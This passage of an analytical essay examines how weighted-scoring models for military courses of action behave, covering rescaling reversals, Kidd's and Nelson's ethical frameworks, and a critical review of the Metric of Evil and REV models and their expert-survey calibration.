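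It would also make sense to vary the weights before trusting the winner. In an example from the UK guidance, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. A modest change, which raises the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and trims two others by 5 points each, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. (The guidance prints one of that option's scores inconsistently, as 40 and as 80, and the totals only work with 80.)

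### Fixed priorities and undominated options

A designer who doesn't want to set exchange rates can rank the criteria in a fixed order. The software compares options on the top criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. In the example, B wins if civilian deaths rank first, A wins if success does, and C wins if own casualties do, so each undominated plan wins under some order.

Under a strict ranking of criteria, the lower criteria almost never count, because estimates rarely tie exactly. If civilian deaths come first, a plan that kills 8 people and has a 10% chance of success beats a plan that kills 9 and has a 90% chance. Treating small differences as ties lets the lower criteria count, but it can produce a cycle in which every plan loses to another. Suppose three plans would kill 8, 12 and 16 civilians, with success chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, and any difference of 5 deaths or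 fewer counts as a tie. The 16-death plan beats the 12-death plan on success, the 12-death plan beats the 8-death plan on success, and the 8-death plan beats the 16-death plan on deaths. Grouping deaths into bands of ten avoids the cycle, but it separates 10 deaths from 11 while treating 11 and 20 as equal.

Alternatively, the software can delete the dominated options and show the commander the rest. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, another British handbook, has analysts check for dominance before they set any weights. In the example, the commander would see A, B and C with their real figures and choose among them. Nobody has to state a weight, and the only assumption about the value of a life built into the software is that fewer deaths are better than more.

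This works well for four plans and less well for the long lists that software can generate. If 100 plans had random and unrelated scores, on average about 5 would be undominated with two criteria, 14 with three and 28 with four. Real lists of undominated plans would probably be longer, since plans that are safer for troops are often worse for civilians. A commander with twenty minutes can't weigh up 28 plans, so somebody has to shorten the list, which again requires weights or priorities.

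One advantage of showing the undominated options is that they can include a plan that no choice of weights would rank first. Suppose one plan scores 1 and 0 on two criteria, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. The compromise is undominated, but its weighted average is always 0.4, while the better of the other two plans always gets at least 0.5. A program that shows only the top-scoring plan will never show the compromise, even to a commander who would have liked it.

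### How an atrocious option changes the winner

Now the staff adds plan E, with a 0.85 chance of success, 30 own casualties and 200 civilian deaths. A is better on all three criteria, so nobody would pick E. With the civilian-heavy weights unchanged, the totals become:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without E | 0.53 | **0.71** | 0.51 | 0.52 | – |
| With E | **0.87** | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

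A now beats B because adding E changed the scale for civilian deaths. Neither plan has changed, and the commander still gives civilian deaths a weight of 0.4. Before E was added, A had the most civilian deaths on the list, 40, and scored 0 on that criterion. With E on the list, the scale runs from 8 deaths to 200, and A scores (200 − 40) ÷ 192 = 0.83. The weight of 0.4 now covers a range six times as wide, so each civilian death lowers a plan's score by only a sixth as much as before. One civilian death used to count as much as 2.8 own casualties and now counts as much as 0.47.

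Adding a plan can also change the result when the staff uses ranks. If the staff ranks the four original plans on each criterion and applies the civilian-heavy weights, B wins with a total of 1.8 to A's 2.4, since lower totals are better. When E is added, B drops one place on both success and own casualties, and A and B tie at 2.4.

An officer who wanted A could add E on purpose. An option like E could also get onto the list by accident, because staffs pad their lists with throwaway options and a program that drafts hundreds of plans will produce some terrible ones.

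A narrow range causes the opposite error. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches the $200 spread across the full scale from 0 to 10. The cheapest car wins with 7.0, against 4.1 and 3.0 for the others, even though they are worse only on price. (Monat prints 0.3 for the last score, apparently a slip.) Similarly, if a staff's plans all kill either 11 or 12 civilians, rescaling scores some of them 0 and the others 1, and a difference of one death can decide the ranking.

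### Scales fixed in advance

In theory, the staff can correct the error by changing the weights whenever the range changes. The range of civilian deaths has grown sixfold, so the weight on civilian deaths must also grow sixfold relative to the others. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.13, 0.07 and 0.80, and B then wins by 0.90 to 0.84.

The UK guidance includes this correction in its method for setting weights. A "swing weight" depends on how much it matters to move from the worst option on a criterion to the best. The staff would ask the commander whether it matters more to cut civilian deaths from 40 to 8 or to raise the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.90. Once E is on the list, the question is about cutting deaths from 200 to 8, so the answer should change. The guidance says weights must not come from importance alone, and gives the example of a family choosing among cars that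 are about equally safe. Safety matters a great deal to the family but differs little between the cars, so it should get a low weight.

The evidence suggests that people are bad at this adjustment. Researchers measure it with an index that equals 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat reviews eight studies, two of which found an average of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs. How the staff asks for weights evidently matters, but no method produced full adjustment.

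In the example, a partial correction may not be enough. To keep B ranked first after E is added, the commander would have to raise the weight on civilian deaths from 0.4 to about 0.69. Raising it to 0.6 would feel like a large concession, but A would still win. Monat also reports a suggestion by the researchers Beattie and Baron that people may have moral grounds for keeping their weights constant. If so, commanders might be most reluctant to change the weight on civilian deaths, since a commander who has said how much civilian life matters has no obvious reason to revise that judgment because a worse plan has been added.

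Monat's remedy is to keep the weights and change how the scales are set. Before seeing the options, the decision-maker says what results would deserve the lowest and highest scores on each criterion. Suppose the staff set these lowest and highest points at 0.5 and 1 for success, 50 and 0 for own casualties, and 50 and 0 for civilian deaths. With the civilian-heavy weights, B then beats A by 0.60 to 0.52, and E can't change either total.

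This prevents the reversal, but the result still depends on the end points. If the staff had scaled civilian deaths from 100 to 0 instead, with the same weights, A would have won by 0.68 to 0.63. Monat prefers ordinary importance weights with fixed scales and doubts that swing weights should be added, because he thinks they would correct for range twice. But a weight of 0.4 has no definite meaning until someone specifies the range of deaths it covers. It seems safer for the commander to set the end points and weights together, before any options exist, and to check the resulting exchange rate.

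A fixed scale can also give the same score to plans with very different death tolls. If the software gives 0 to any plan with 50 or more deaths, a plan that kills 200 people scores the same as one that kills 50. Plans beyond the end of the scale need either a negative score or a hard limit that removes them.

Deleting dominated options before rescaling would have removed E, but only because E was worse than A on every criterion. If E had a 0.92 chance of success, no option would dominate it, and A would still overtake B, by 0.85 to 0.69. A legal filter would probably exclude a plan that kills 200 civilians for such a small advantage. But unless the scales are fixed, the filter has to run before the rescaling, because running it on the final ranking would remove E and leave A in first place.

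### Kidd's ethical threshold

Weights and scales only record a trade-off that somebody is willing to make. Two master's theses at the US Air Force Institute of Technology are attempts to describe the trade-off between moral and other considerations. In *The Limits of Moral Principle*, Kidd (1986) set out to write a case study of the Challenger space shuttle accident, but found no satisfactory standard for judging ethical behaviour and drew one up instead.

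Kidd's diagram plots how good the end is on the vertical axis and how severe the means are on the horizontal axis. Pursuing a bad end is unethical whatever the means, and pursuing a good end by mild means is acceptable, so the hard cases lie in the quarter where good ends meet severe means. Kidd draws a line through that quarter at 45 degrees from the origin and calls it an "ethical indifference curve". An act above the line is ethical because the good of its end outweighs the severity of its means. He argues for the slope by treating the means as a sacrifice. If a person gives up one good to get another of exactly equal value, either choice is justified, and the act lies on the line.

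The argument is sound within its limits, but it needs both axes to use the same unit, and Kidd doesn't provide one. Without a unit, the line represents only the principle that nobody should give up a greater good for a lesser one, and a commander can't use it to decide whether capturing a bridge is worth 40 lives.

Another boundary depends on a person's role. Society lets police officers, but not vigilantes, use deadly force, so a severe act can be permissible for one person and unethical for another. The 45-degree line still applies within a role, so an officer may not shoot someone for a traffic offence.

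Kidd's main example uses a priority order, with the least severe method first, rather than a score. A society needs some extremely valuable information. It can ask for it, offer to buy it, or lie, steal, kidnap or kill for it. The first two methods each have a 5% chance of working, and the third has an 80% chance. Choosing by expected value would favour the third, but Kidd says the manager must ask first, then offer to buy, and turn to force only when both have failed. This order depends on each failure leaving the next method available, which is often untrue in war. For example, a commander who invites a garrison to surrender may lose the advantage of surprise.

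Kidd nevertheless wanted to derive numbers from his diagram. He recommended adding a "moral coefficient" to decision formulas, including those of linear programming, a method for maximizing a weighted sum within a set of limits. He didn't work out any coefficients. He also set no limit on which means could be justified, since he held that every known moral principle could justifiably be sacrificed for some higher, undiscovered one.

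### Nelson's hierarchy and the bombing of Schweinfurt

Five years later, Nelson (1991), in *A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making*, pointed out that Kidd's line resembles an indifference curve, a standard tool of economics. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally well, and its slope shows how much of one the person would give up for a little more of the other. For a weighted sum of two criteria, the curves are straight parallel lines whose slope depends on the weights.

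Nelson also pointed out that the horizontal axis of Kidd's diagram mixes different values, such as truthfulness and human life, when each needs its own curve. A small gain in what Nelson calls "preservation of just social order" might justify a good deal of lying, but only a large gain could justify killing.

He therefore replaced the single line with a tree of values. "The good life" is at the top and divides into justice and loyalty to the state. Loyalty covers obedience to the law, obedience to superiors, and professional competence. Justice covers preserving a just social order and preserving human life. The branch for human life separates friendly from enemy lives and combatants from noncombatants.

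Nelson's tree is a compensatory model, so it allows trade-offs, but it has one hard limit. Any decision that involves intentionally killing noncombatants is "not viable", while unintentional killing has to be proportionate to what the attack achieves. Nelson draws here on the theologian Paul Ramsey, who argued that only ends can justify means but that some means cannot be justified by any end.

Nelson tested the tree on the American raids on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, in Germany. By his account, the Americans lost 36 of 230 bombers in the raid of 17 August 1943 and cut bearing production by 35%. The raid of 14 October cut production by 67%, but of the 291 bombers that set out, 60 went missing and 5 more crashed in England. About 600 men were missing. The commander could attack again at once, while the factories were still vulnerable, or wait until long-range fighters could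 escort the bombers.

Nelson assumed that daylight bombing was accurate enough to leave civilian casualties out of the decision, which removed the criterion that makes most bombing decisions hard. He rated waiting and attacking at once as equal on nearly everything else. Waiting was better for the lives of American airmen, and so for justice, while attacking at once was better on professional competence, and so for loyalty to the state. He then drew two possible sets of indifference curves, one favouring waiting and the other an immediate attack.

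The tree doesn't determine which set of curves is right. Nelson assumed that this commander would not accept the loss of justice, and concluded that the raid should wait. The real commanders also waited, and the Americans didn't bomb the bearing factories again until the following February. Nelson took the match as support for his model, but he could have fitted an immediate attack equally well by choosing the other set of curves. The test shows that the tree can describe the dilemma, but gives no evidence that it can predict or improve a decision.

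The result also depends on which deaths are included in the tree. Nelson quotes Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have stopped arms production within four months. If Speer was right, waiting may have prolonged the war and led to many more deaths. Nelson entered the military benefit of an early attack under competence but left out the lives it might have saved, so only the airmen's lives affected his comparison.

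He left the numerical weights to later research, and suggested surveys of Air Force personnel to estimate the curves.

### Harms that may not be traded

Many people would object that a commander may not trade civilian lives for a better chance of taking a hill, and that a formula permitting the trade is wrong whatever weights it uses. The formula also takes no account of whether deaths are intended. Forty deaths as a side effect of shelling a command post lower the total by the same amount as forty deaths from deliberately shelling a market.

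Some military teachers avoid totals. Kem (2006), in *The Use of the "Ethical Triangle" in Military Ethical Decision Making*, gives a fuller account of the ethical triangle, the method that Blanding never saw a unit emphasise. The officer describes the dilemma as a conflict between two goods, such as justice and mercy, then applies three tests without adding up the results. Kem finds it hard to say that any one of the Army's official values, which include loyalty and integrity, is worth more than another. The officer can also add a new option during the process, which a program that scores a fixed list can't do. However, the method gives no rule for resolving disagreements between the tests, so the officer still has to choose.

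Defenders of scoring reply that anyone who chooses between plans is already trading some outcomes for others. A commander who picks A over B accepts 32 more civilian deaths in return for 25 fewer own casualties and a chance of success 10 percentage points higher. Refusing to write down the exchange rate saves none of those civilians, and it makes it harder for others to question the choice or notice if the same commander used a very different rate the week before. Nelson adds that trade-offs are unavoidable in war because the enemy resists, whereas an unopposed force could achieve its aims without giving anything up.

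The reply is convincing about A and B, assuming that both are lawful, but it doesn't show that everything has an exchange rate. A commander who would never shell a market has no hidden rate, because no gain would change the answer. A designer can imitate this refusal by making deliberate attacks on civilians a yes-or-no criterion with a weight $w$ above 0.5. A plan that includes such an attack can then score at most $1 - w$, and a plan without one scores at least $w$, so the plan without one always ranks higher. But if every plan includes such an attack, the score still ranks one of them first, whereas a hard limit would reject them all.

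For lawful harm, the reply also claims too much if it means that a choice reveals the commander's weights. In the original example, choosing B over A shows only that

$$w_{\text{civilian}} > 0.29\,w_{\text{success}} + 0.56\,w_{\text{own}}$$

Many different sets of weights satisfy this, and some would rank the next pair of plans differently from others. To narrow them down, a researcher has to collect many more choices, preferably from people whose judgement the commander has reason to trust.

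## Weights fitted to experts' choices

Calibration derives a model's weights from people's choices. Researchers show a selected group pairs of courses of action, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model's weights until its choices match theirs as closely as possible. This helps because people are bad at setting weights directly. A team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville made the two best-documented attempts at this for military planning, the Metric of Evil and its successor, the Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model.

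### The Metric of Evil

The US Army funded the Metric to give commanders an ethical comparison of two possible actions. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe how it works. "Evil" here means harm that the actor intends or could anticipate, including damage to infrastructure and breaches of treaties as well as deaths and injuries. For each action, the user estimates 27 consequences, such as the number of non-combatants killed, people made homeless and cultural sites destroyed, and states whether each consequence is intended or only foreseen. The program then calculates

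$$E = \sum_i n_i^{D}\, m_i^{F}\, w_i$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of consequence $i$, $m_i$ is a number for how far the actor intends it, and $w_i$ is its weight. $D$ controls how much each additional harm adds. If $D$ is 0.5, for example, 400 deaths count 20 times as much as one death. $F$ controls how much intention matters. The program reports which action has the lower total, or that the two are about equal.

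To set these numbers, the team asked 35 experts to judge historical cases. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers and Army civilians, and the rest were religious professionals or professors in fields such as philosophy and history. One question was whether the United States or the Taliban had acted with more evil in Operation Enduring Freedom, the American campaign in Afghanistan. *Metric of Evil*, the University of Alabama in Huntsville's page about the project, defines accuracy as agreement with the experts. By that standard, the best version of the program was about as accurate as the human raters.

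The fitting that produced this result gave 90% of the weight to non-combatants killed, 7% to non-combatants captured or missing, and 3% to enemy soldiers captured or missing. Everything else, including wounded civilians and the force's own dead, received no weight. These weights are strange, because the experts are unlikely to have cared about captured enemy soldiers but not about wounded children. With 27 weights to set and only four historical cases, the fitting probably picked up peculiarities of those cases. Reed and Jones also suggest that non-combatant deaths may dominate only because of the particular cases and the small sample.

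Later evidence supports that suspicion. When the team refitted the Metric to a new survey, civilian casualties accounted for 51% of its valuation, and the destruction of friendly utilities, which previously had no weight, accounted for around 40%. Intention had much less weight than before. The new survey had different respondents as well as different scenarios, but experts' values seem unlikely to have changed that much.

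In *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) explain why they stopped basing their model on consequences. The first calibration suggested that experts asked only whether an action was meant to kill civilians, which the team thought too simple an account of ethical judgement. The Metric also couldn't weigh lives against ideals. One participant had asked how many casualties would be justified in defence of capitalism, communism or a warlord's power. In addition, some raters had replaced the official definition of "evil" with their own.

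### The REV equation and its four principles

The REV model compares two courses of action, $A$ and $B$, by the ethical principles each violates:

$$\Delta V_{AB} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} (v_{Bj} - v_{Aj})\,w_j$$

Here $v_{Aj}$ is the extent to which $A$ violates principle $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that principle. If the total is positive, $B$ is the worse violation and the model should suggest $A$. If it is negative, the model should suggest $B$, and at zero it suggests neither. (The printed rule has the first two cases the wrong way round. This is presumably a slip, because a program that followed it would always suggest the worse option.)

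The team defends this simple formula by citing the psychologist Dawes, who found that people are good at picking out the factors that matter but poor at combining them. Simple weighted sums have therefore often outperformed human judges, sometimes even with random weights. But in one of Dawes's examples, students' grades and test scores predicted how their teachers later rated them, so the predictions could be checked against an outside result. The REV model has no such result to check against because it predicts only the experts' opinions.

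The team chose the principles by comparing four sources. The philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties and a standard set of principles for medical ethics each had a weight of 1. The American law of armed conflict and the Catholic Church's just war doctrine each had a weight of 2 because they deal with war directly. Each principle's score was the sum of the weights of the sources that contain it. Four of the eleven principles scored above 3, out of a possible 6, and were included in the model.

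| Principle | What it requires | Selection score | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian non-maleficence | Avoid harm to civilians, especially intentional harm | 6 | 1.00 |
| Necessity | Act only if the action is militarily necessary and attempts at a peaceful solution have failed | 4 | 0.65 |
| Proportionality | Don't cause damage far in excess of what the aggression caused | 5 | 0.25 |
| Prospect of success | Don't inflict harm for a lost cause | 4 | 0.00 |

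The principle that only a proper authority may order the action scored 3, just below the cutoff. Avoiding harm to combatants scored 2, so the model does not consider soldiers' deaths separately.

### Six dilemmas

The four principles form six pairs, and the team wrote one scenario for each pair. Each scenario offers two options, one that violates the first principle of the pair and one that violates the second. Neither option is meant to significantly violate the other two principles. The situations come from real conflicts, but the countries are fictional.

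| Scenario and historical basis | Option A, and what it violates | Option B, and what it violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | Stop a blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue it: necessity |
| 2. Kashmir dispute | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality |
| 3. US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Rural patrols: prospect of success |
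| 4. Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
| 5. Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45 | Surrender unconditionally: necessity | Launch a counter-offensive: prospect of success |
| 6. Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Military rescue: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

A human decides which principle each option violates, and the model takes that decision as input. Some of these decisions are debatable. In scenario 5, for instance, it is hard to see how surrendering violates a rule that military action must be necessary.

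### The border encroachment

Scenario 2 shows how much depends on these labels. Two countries, Green and Purple, both have nuclear weapons and have skirmished for three years over a border province that Green controls. Each has suffered about 2,500 combatant casualties. Purple troops cross the border, seize a village and won't let its inhabitants leave. The respondent advises Green, which has two ways to force the troops out, both certain to work.

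Green could storm the village. The assault would cause 25 Green and about 40 Purple military casualties, and about 700 civilian casualties, half of them Green citizens and half Purple immigrants. It would also destroy two cultural sites. Green could instead bomb the large base across the border that supplies the Purple troops. That would cause 5,000 combatant casualties, mostly Purple, and damage or destroy ten historical landmarks and five facilities that supply utilities to civilians. Purple has already evacuated the civilians near the base, so there would be no civilian casualties, but Purple would probably see the strike as a deliberate and dangerous escalation.

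The team labels the assault a violation of civilian non-maleficence and the air strike a violation of proportionality. With a 1 for each violation and the fitted weights, the total is

$$\Delta V_{AB} = (0-1)\times 1.00 + (1-0)\times 0.25 = -0.75$$

so the model suggests the air strike.

A military lawyer would probably have labelled the options differently. Soldiers at an enemy base are lawful targets, so their deaths don't count towards legal proportionality, but damage to the landmarks and utilities does, so the air strike could still be unlawful. The assault raises a harder legal question because it would cause 700 civilian casualties to recapture one village. If a lawyer judged the assault disproportionate and the air strike proportionate, the assault would violate both principles and the air strike would violate neither, so there would be no dilemma.

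The REV definition is closer to the Catechism's rule that a defensive war must not produce evils graver than the one it removes. Those evils can sensibly include soldiers' deaths. The rule is a respectable ethical idea, but a planning aid that uses a legal term for something else will confuse its users, and a commander cannot learn from the weight of 0.25 how experts value proportionality in the legal sense.

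The scenario also contains a risk of nuclear war. A respondent who preferred the assault may have thought 5,000 military casualties worse than 700 civilian ones, or feared escalation. In either case, the survey records the respondent as giving less importance to civilian non-maleficence than to proportionality.

### The survey and the fitting

The online survey was completed by 141 people. The software put the scenarios and options in random order and named the countries after colours, leaving out red and blue because of their associations. Respondents rated which option was ethically preferable on a five-point scale, from one option clearly preferable, through neither, to the other clearly preferable. They took about 17.5 minutes on average to complete all six scenarios.

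Fifty-one respondents classified themselves as military experts, 35 as humanities experts and 55 as neither. The military category included government civilians as well as anyone with specific training or experience from military service, so a "military expert" need not have commanded anyone or chosen a course of action. The humanities category included holders of advanced degrees in fields from ethics to sociology, as well as religious leaders, counsellors and social workers. Of the 78% of respondents who gave some personal details, 18%, or about 20 people, reported combat experience. The team contacted more than 1,000 people directly and asked experts to forward the invitation, so the 86 experts weren't a random sample of either profession.

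Two raters matched on a scenario if they favoured the same option, however strongly, or if both chose neither. For each set of weights, a program split the 86 experts at random into two halves and used one half as the standard. It compared all the other raters with that half, including the remaining experts, the non-experts, the Metric of Evil, the REV model and 1,000 simulated raters that answered at random. It repeated the split at least 300 times. The team first tried all $5^4 = 625$ combinations of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four weights, and then about 100 small random variations on the best of them.

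The agreement score is a version of Goodman and Kruskal's gamma,

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ counts matches and $D$ counts mismatches. It runs from −1 to 1, and a group that matches the experts on a share $m$ of comparisons scores $2m - 1$. Converting the scores back into shares makes them easier to read.

| Group | Raters | Agreement with experts (γ) | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
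| REV, fitted weights | 1 | −0.0650 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted | 1 | −0.2442 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | 51 | −0.2455 | 37.7% |
| All experts | 86 | −0.2515 | 37.4% |
| All humans | 141 | −0.2557 | 37.2% |
| Non-experts | 55 | −0.2589 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | 35 | −0.2603 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | 1,000 | −0.2727 | 36.4% |
| REV, civilian principle only | 1 | −0.3783 | 31.1% |
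| REV, all weights equal | 1 | −0.6438 | 17.8% |

Reed and colleagues' primary finding is that the model agreed with the experts more than any other class of raters did, including other experts. The table also shows that the experts matched one another only about one percentage point more often than random answers matched them. The humanities experts did slightly worse than the non-experts, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

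The significance tests warrant some caution because they treat 1,000 random splits of the same 86 people as 1,000 separate observations. More splits would make almost any difference significant without adding any new opinions.

### The majority-answer effect

A model with no ethical insight can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 60% of experts prefer one option and 40% the other. A program that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen experts agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time.

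The same is true of any number of answers. If $p_k$ is the share of experts who give answer $k$, and $p_{\max}$ is the largest share, then

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; p_{\max}\sum_k p_k \;=\; p_{\max}$$

The left side is the chance that two experts match, and the right side is the chance that the majority answer matches one of them. The two sides are equal only if all the answers given were equally popular.

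Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the effect in simulations of people labelling data. A program could agree with a human labeller more than two labellers agreed with each other, especially when the labellers were erratic and used different underlying rules. Many researchers had assumed that this was impossible.

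The effect is large enough to explain the REV result. The equal-weights version ties on every scenario and always answers "neither", so its 17.8% is the average share of experts who chose neither. The fitted version's answers had an average share of 46.8%, which leaves 35.4% for the opposite answers. If every scenario had split 46.8 to 35.4 to 17.8, two experts would have agreed about 37% of the time, and the reported figure is 37.4%. Giving the most popular answer to each of the six scenarios, without using any principles, would have scored at least as high as the model.

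The team also fitted and scored the model on the same six scenarios. They split the experts in half, but the program chose the weights by their average performance over all the splits, so every expert's answers influenced the weights. Some of the 46.8% must therefore be luck. If the 86 experts had chosen "neither" as often as they did and otherwise tossed a coin between the two options, each scenario would still have leaned one way by chance. The best-fitting order of the principles would then have matched the experts about 44% of the time, which is only slightly below the reported figure.

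A better test would use new scenarios and new experts. Leaving out one scenario at a time wouldn't be enough. Without the scenario that sets civilian harm against necessity, for example, the other five would show that both principles outrank proportionality and success, but not which of the two comes first. Three of the six scenarios have this problem, because each compares two principles that are adjacent in the final order.

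If experts differ because each makes occasional mistakes about a question with a right answer, the majority answer is still probably a better guide than one expert's. If they differ because they hold different values, the majority answer is only the view of the largest group. In 2021, Hashimoto and Bernstein, two computer scientists at Stanford, and their colleagues proposed distinguishing these two kinds of disagreement by estimating how consistently each person answers. The REV survey asked each person about each scenario only once, so its results can't be used to distinguish an officer with unusual principles from one who would have answered differently the next day.

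### Only the order of the weights

The survey can determine the order of the fitted weights but not their size. Each scenario sets one principle against another, and the model picks whichever option violates the principle with the lower weight. The weights 1.00, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.00 therefore give the same six answers as 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Four weights can be ordered in only 75 ways, counting ties, so the 625 combinations produced at most 75 different sets of answers. In the second round, small changes that kept the order couldn't alter any answer, so any difference in agreement between those weights came from the random splits.

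The size of the weights matters when an option violates two principles. Suppose plan A violates civilian non-maleficence, and plan B violates both necessity and proportionality. With the fitted weights, A's violation is 1.00 and B's is 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90, so the model suggests B. With weights of 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.00, which fit the survey equally well, B's violation is 1.40, so the model suggests A.

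The weight of zero for prospect of success is also too strong a claim. Reed and colleagues say it means that violations of this principle are always less important than violations of the other three, which follows from its last place in the order. But a weight of exactly zero also means that when two plans are otherwise equal, the model gives the same score to one likely to succeed and one that will kill people with no hope of success. None of the scenarios given to the experts included that choice.

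The equal-weights result isn't evidence against treating the principles as equal, either. That version came last because equal weights always produce the answer "neither" in these scenarios. In scenarios where one option violated two principles and the other violated one, it would have given a different answer and might have done well.

If each violation is scored yes or no, the team's weights work as a fixed order of priority. An option that violates civilian non-maleficence loses to any option that doesn't, even one that violates all three other principles, because 1.00 is more than 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.00. This casts doubt on the team's second main finding, that no principle completely overshadowed the others.

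The survey does support that finding in another way. The version of the model that uses only the civilian principle selects "neither" in the three scenarios where civilian harm isn't at stake, and the option that respects the principle in the other three. It matched 31.1% of the experts' answers overall, so even if it matched none in the first three scenarios, it matched at most 62% in the other three. At least 38% of the experts' answers to the civilian dilemmas therefore didn't favour the option that respects the principle, a division that the fitted weights don't show.

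Pooling can produce a ranking that nobody holds. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which tested five language models instead of people. They showed each model pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, using 12 sets of examples that varied in severity and in which violation came first. Only 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices were consistent with any ranking. Averaging each model's answers gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the sets that had gone into it.

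The REV survey could have the same problem. If each expert had a 46.8% chance of agreeing with the model on each scenario, and the answers were independent, only about 1% of experts, or roughly one of the 86, would agree with it on all six. The answers probably weren't independent, so the real number may be higher. Publishing that number alongside the weights would be useful.

A survey can measure the size of weights if it varies several features at once. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) uses such a design on 20 language models. Its scenarios vary the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, so a statistical model can estimate how much each one counts. Researchers could give officers the same kind of survey. The REV team could also have learned more from its own data. An expert who finds an option "clearly"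 preferable probably sees a bigger gap than one who finds it "somewhat" preferable, but the fitting treated those answers as the same.

### Fixed weights and context

Even correctly measured weights might apply only to the situations in the survey. Reed and colleagues' model gives each principle the same weight in every situation, which they acknowledge is questionable. They suggest that self-defence may matter more than justice in one situation and less in another.

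The yes-or-no labels make the difficulty worse. In the border scenario, the model ranks an air strike with 5,000 combatant casualties above an assault with 700 civilian casualties. If the assault caused only seven civilian casualties but an analyst still labelled it a violation of civilian non-maleficence, the ranking would be the same. The equation allows partial violations, but someone would have to decide whether seven casualties count as 0.1 or 0.4, and the survey does not provide a way to do so.

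Research on a civilian dilemma suggests that a model of this sort can take account of context, though doing so makes it more complex. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) examines choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should spare. A simple model based on a few principles predicted those choices less well than a neural network. Adding more features to the simple model closed much of the gap, so people's choices evidently followed patterns that it had missed.

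Reed and colleagues consider separate weights for different classes of scenario, but expect the classes and their weights to be very difficult to define. At the survey's average of about three minutes per scenario, ten classes with six dilemmas each would also take each expert nearly three hours. The staff would then have to decide which class a real operation belongs to, perhaps with little time and a stake in the answer.

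Another approach drops the single set of weights. *ALIGN* (2025) presents a system that lets the user choose the kind of decision-maker a language model should imitate. In one medical triage example, a model told to value moral desert highly prioritizes a person who tried to stop a thief over the thief. A military version could show a commander how a panel's cautious members and its more aggressive members would choose, which seems more honest than showing an average when the panel is split. But it would also let a commander keep changing the profile until the system recommended what the commander had already decided.

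### Misuse and later work

Reed and colleagues also warn that somebody could manipulate the REV weights to justify a questionable course of action. In the border scenario, raising the weight of proportionality above 1.00 would make the model suggest the assault. The Metric's designers meant to keep users from changing its weights. Locking the REV weights wouldn't be enough, however, because an analyst could get the same result by not labelling the assault a violation of civilian non-maleficence. A reviewer would therefore need to see the labels, the reasons for them and who applied them.

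The REV model is easier to inspect than the Metric. A commander can see which principles each option violates and disagree with the labels or the weights, whereas the Metric gave a verdict with no explanation. Reed and Jones feared that some users would distrust such a verdict and that others would accept it uncritically. In their experience with software for hospital nurse managers, people tend to read a simple red or green display as a certain answer, and they admit they have no tested solution. The Metric's developers declined to call it suitable for practical use.

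Like other scoring methods, both models rank one action above the other even if both are unlawful. Reed and Jones suggest adding reference cases that experts agree are permissible or impermissible. Any action less evil than a permissible reference case would pass, and any action at least as evil as an impermissible one would fail. They had not identified such cases for war. The models also need a good pair of options to compare, and one REV respondent complained of often seeing much better options than the two offered.

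Nobody appears to have published a replication of the REV survey with new scenarios or a larger group of commanders. Reed and colleagues proposed extensions, including more principles, more than two options per scenario and trials in law and medicine. In later military research, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes calculating the weights automatically while a simulation tests the options, so that no panel of experts has to supply them.

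## Weights computed from simulation runs

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) starts from the mismatch between how fast simulations produce ethical dilemmas and how fast people can judge them. An expert can judge six dilemmas in about a quarter of an hour, but a simulation can produce thousands overnight, since it can play out a very large number of scenarios and the simulated forces face choices with ethical consequences in each one. At thirty seconds a choice, a person would need about 35 days without a break to settle ten thousand runs with ten choices each.

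Akay and colleagues therefore limit human judgement to before and after the simulation runs. First, a human approves the measures the software will use to score ethical matters. The simulation then runs without interruption and returns a few options, and the commander picks one.

They assume that the ethical attributes can already be measured, and leave indicators for proportionality to future work. This is a big assumption, given Nallur's conclusion that no known governor could determine whether a response is proportional. The remaining problem is how to combine the measures into a weighted sum when nobody is present to set the weights.

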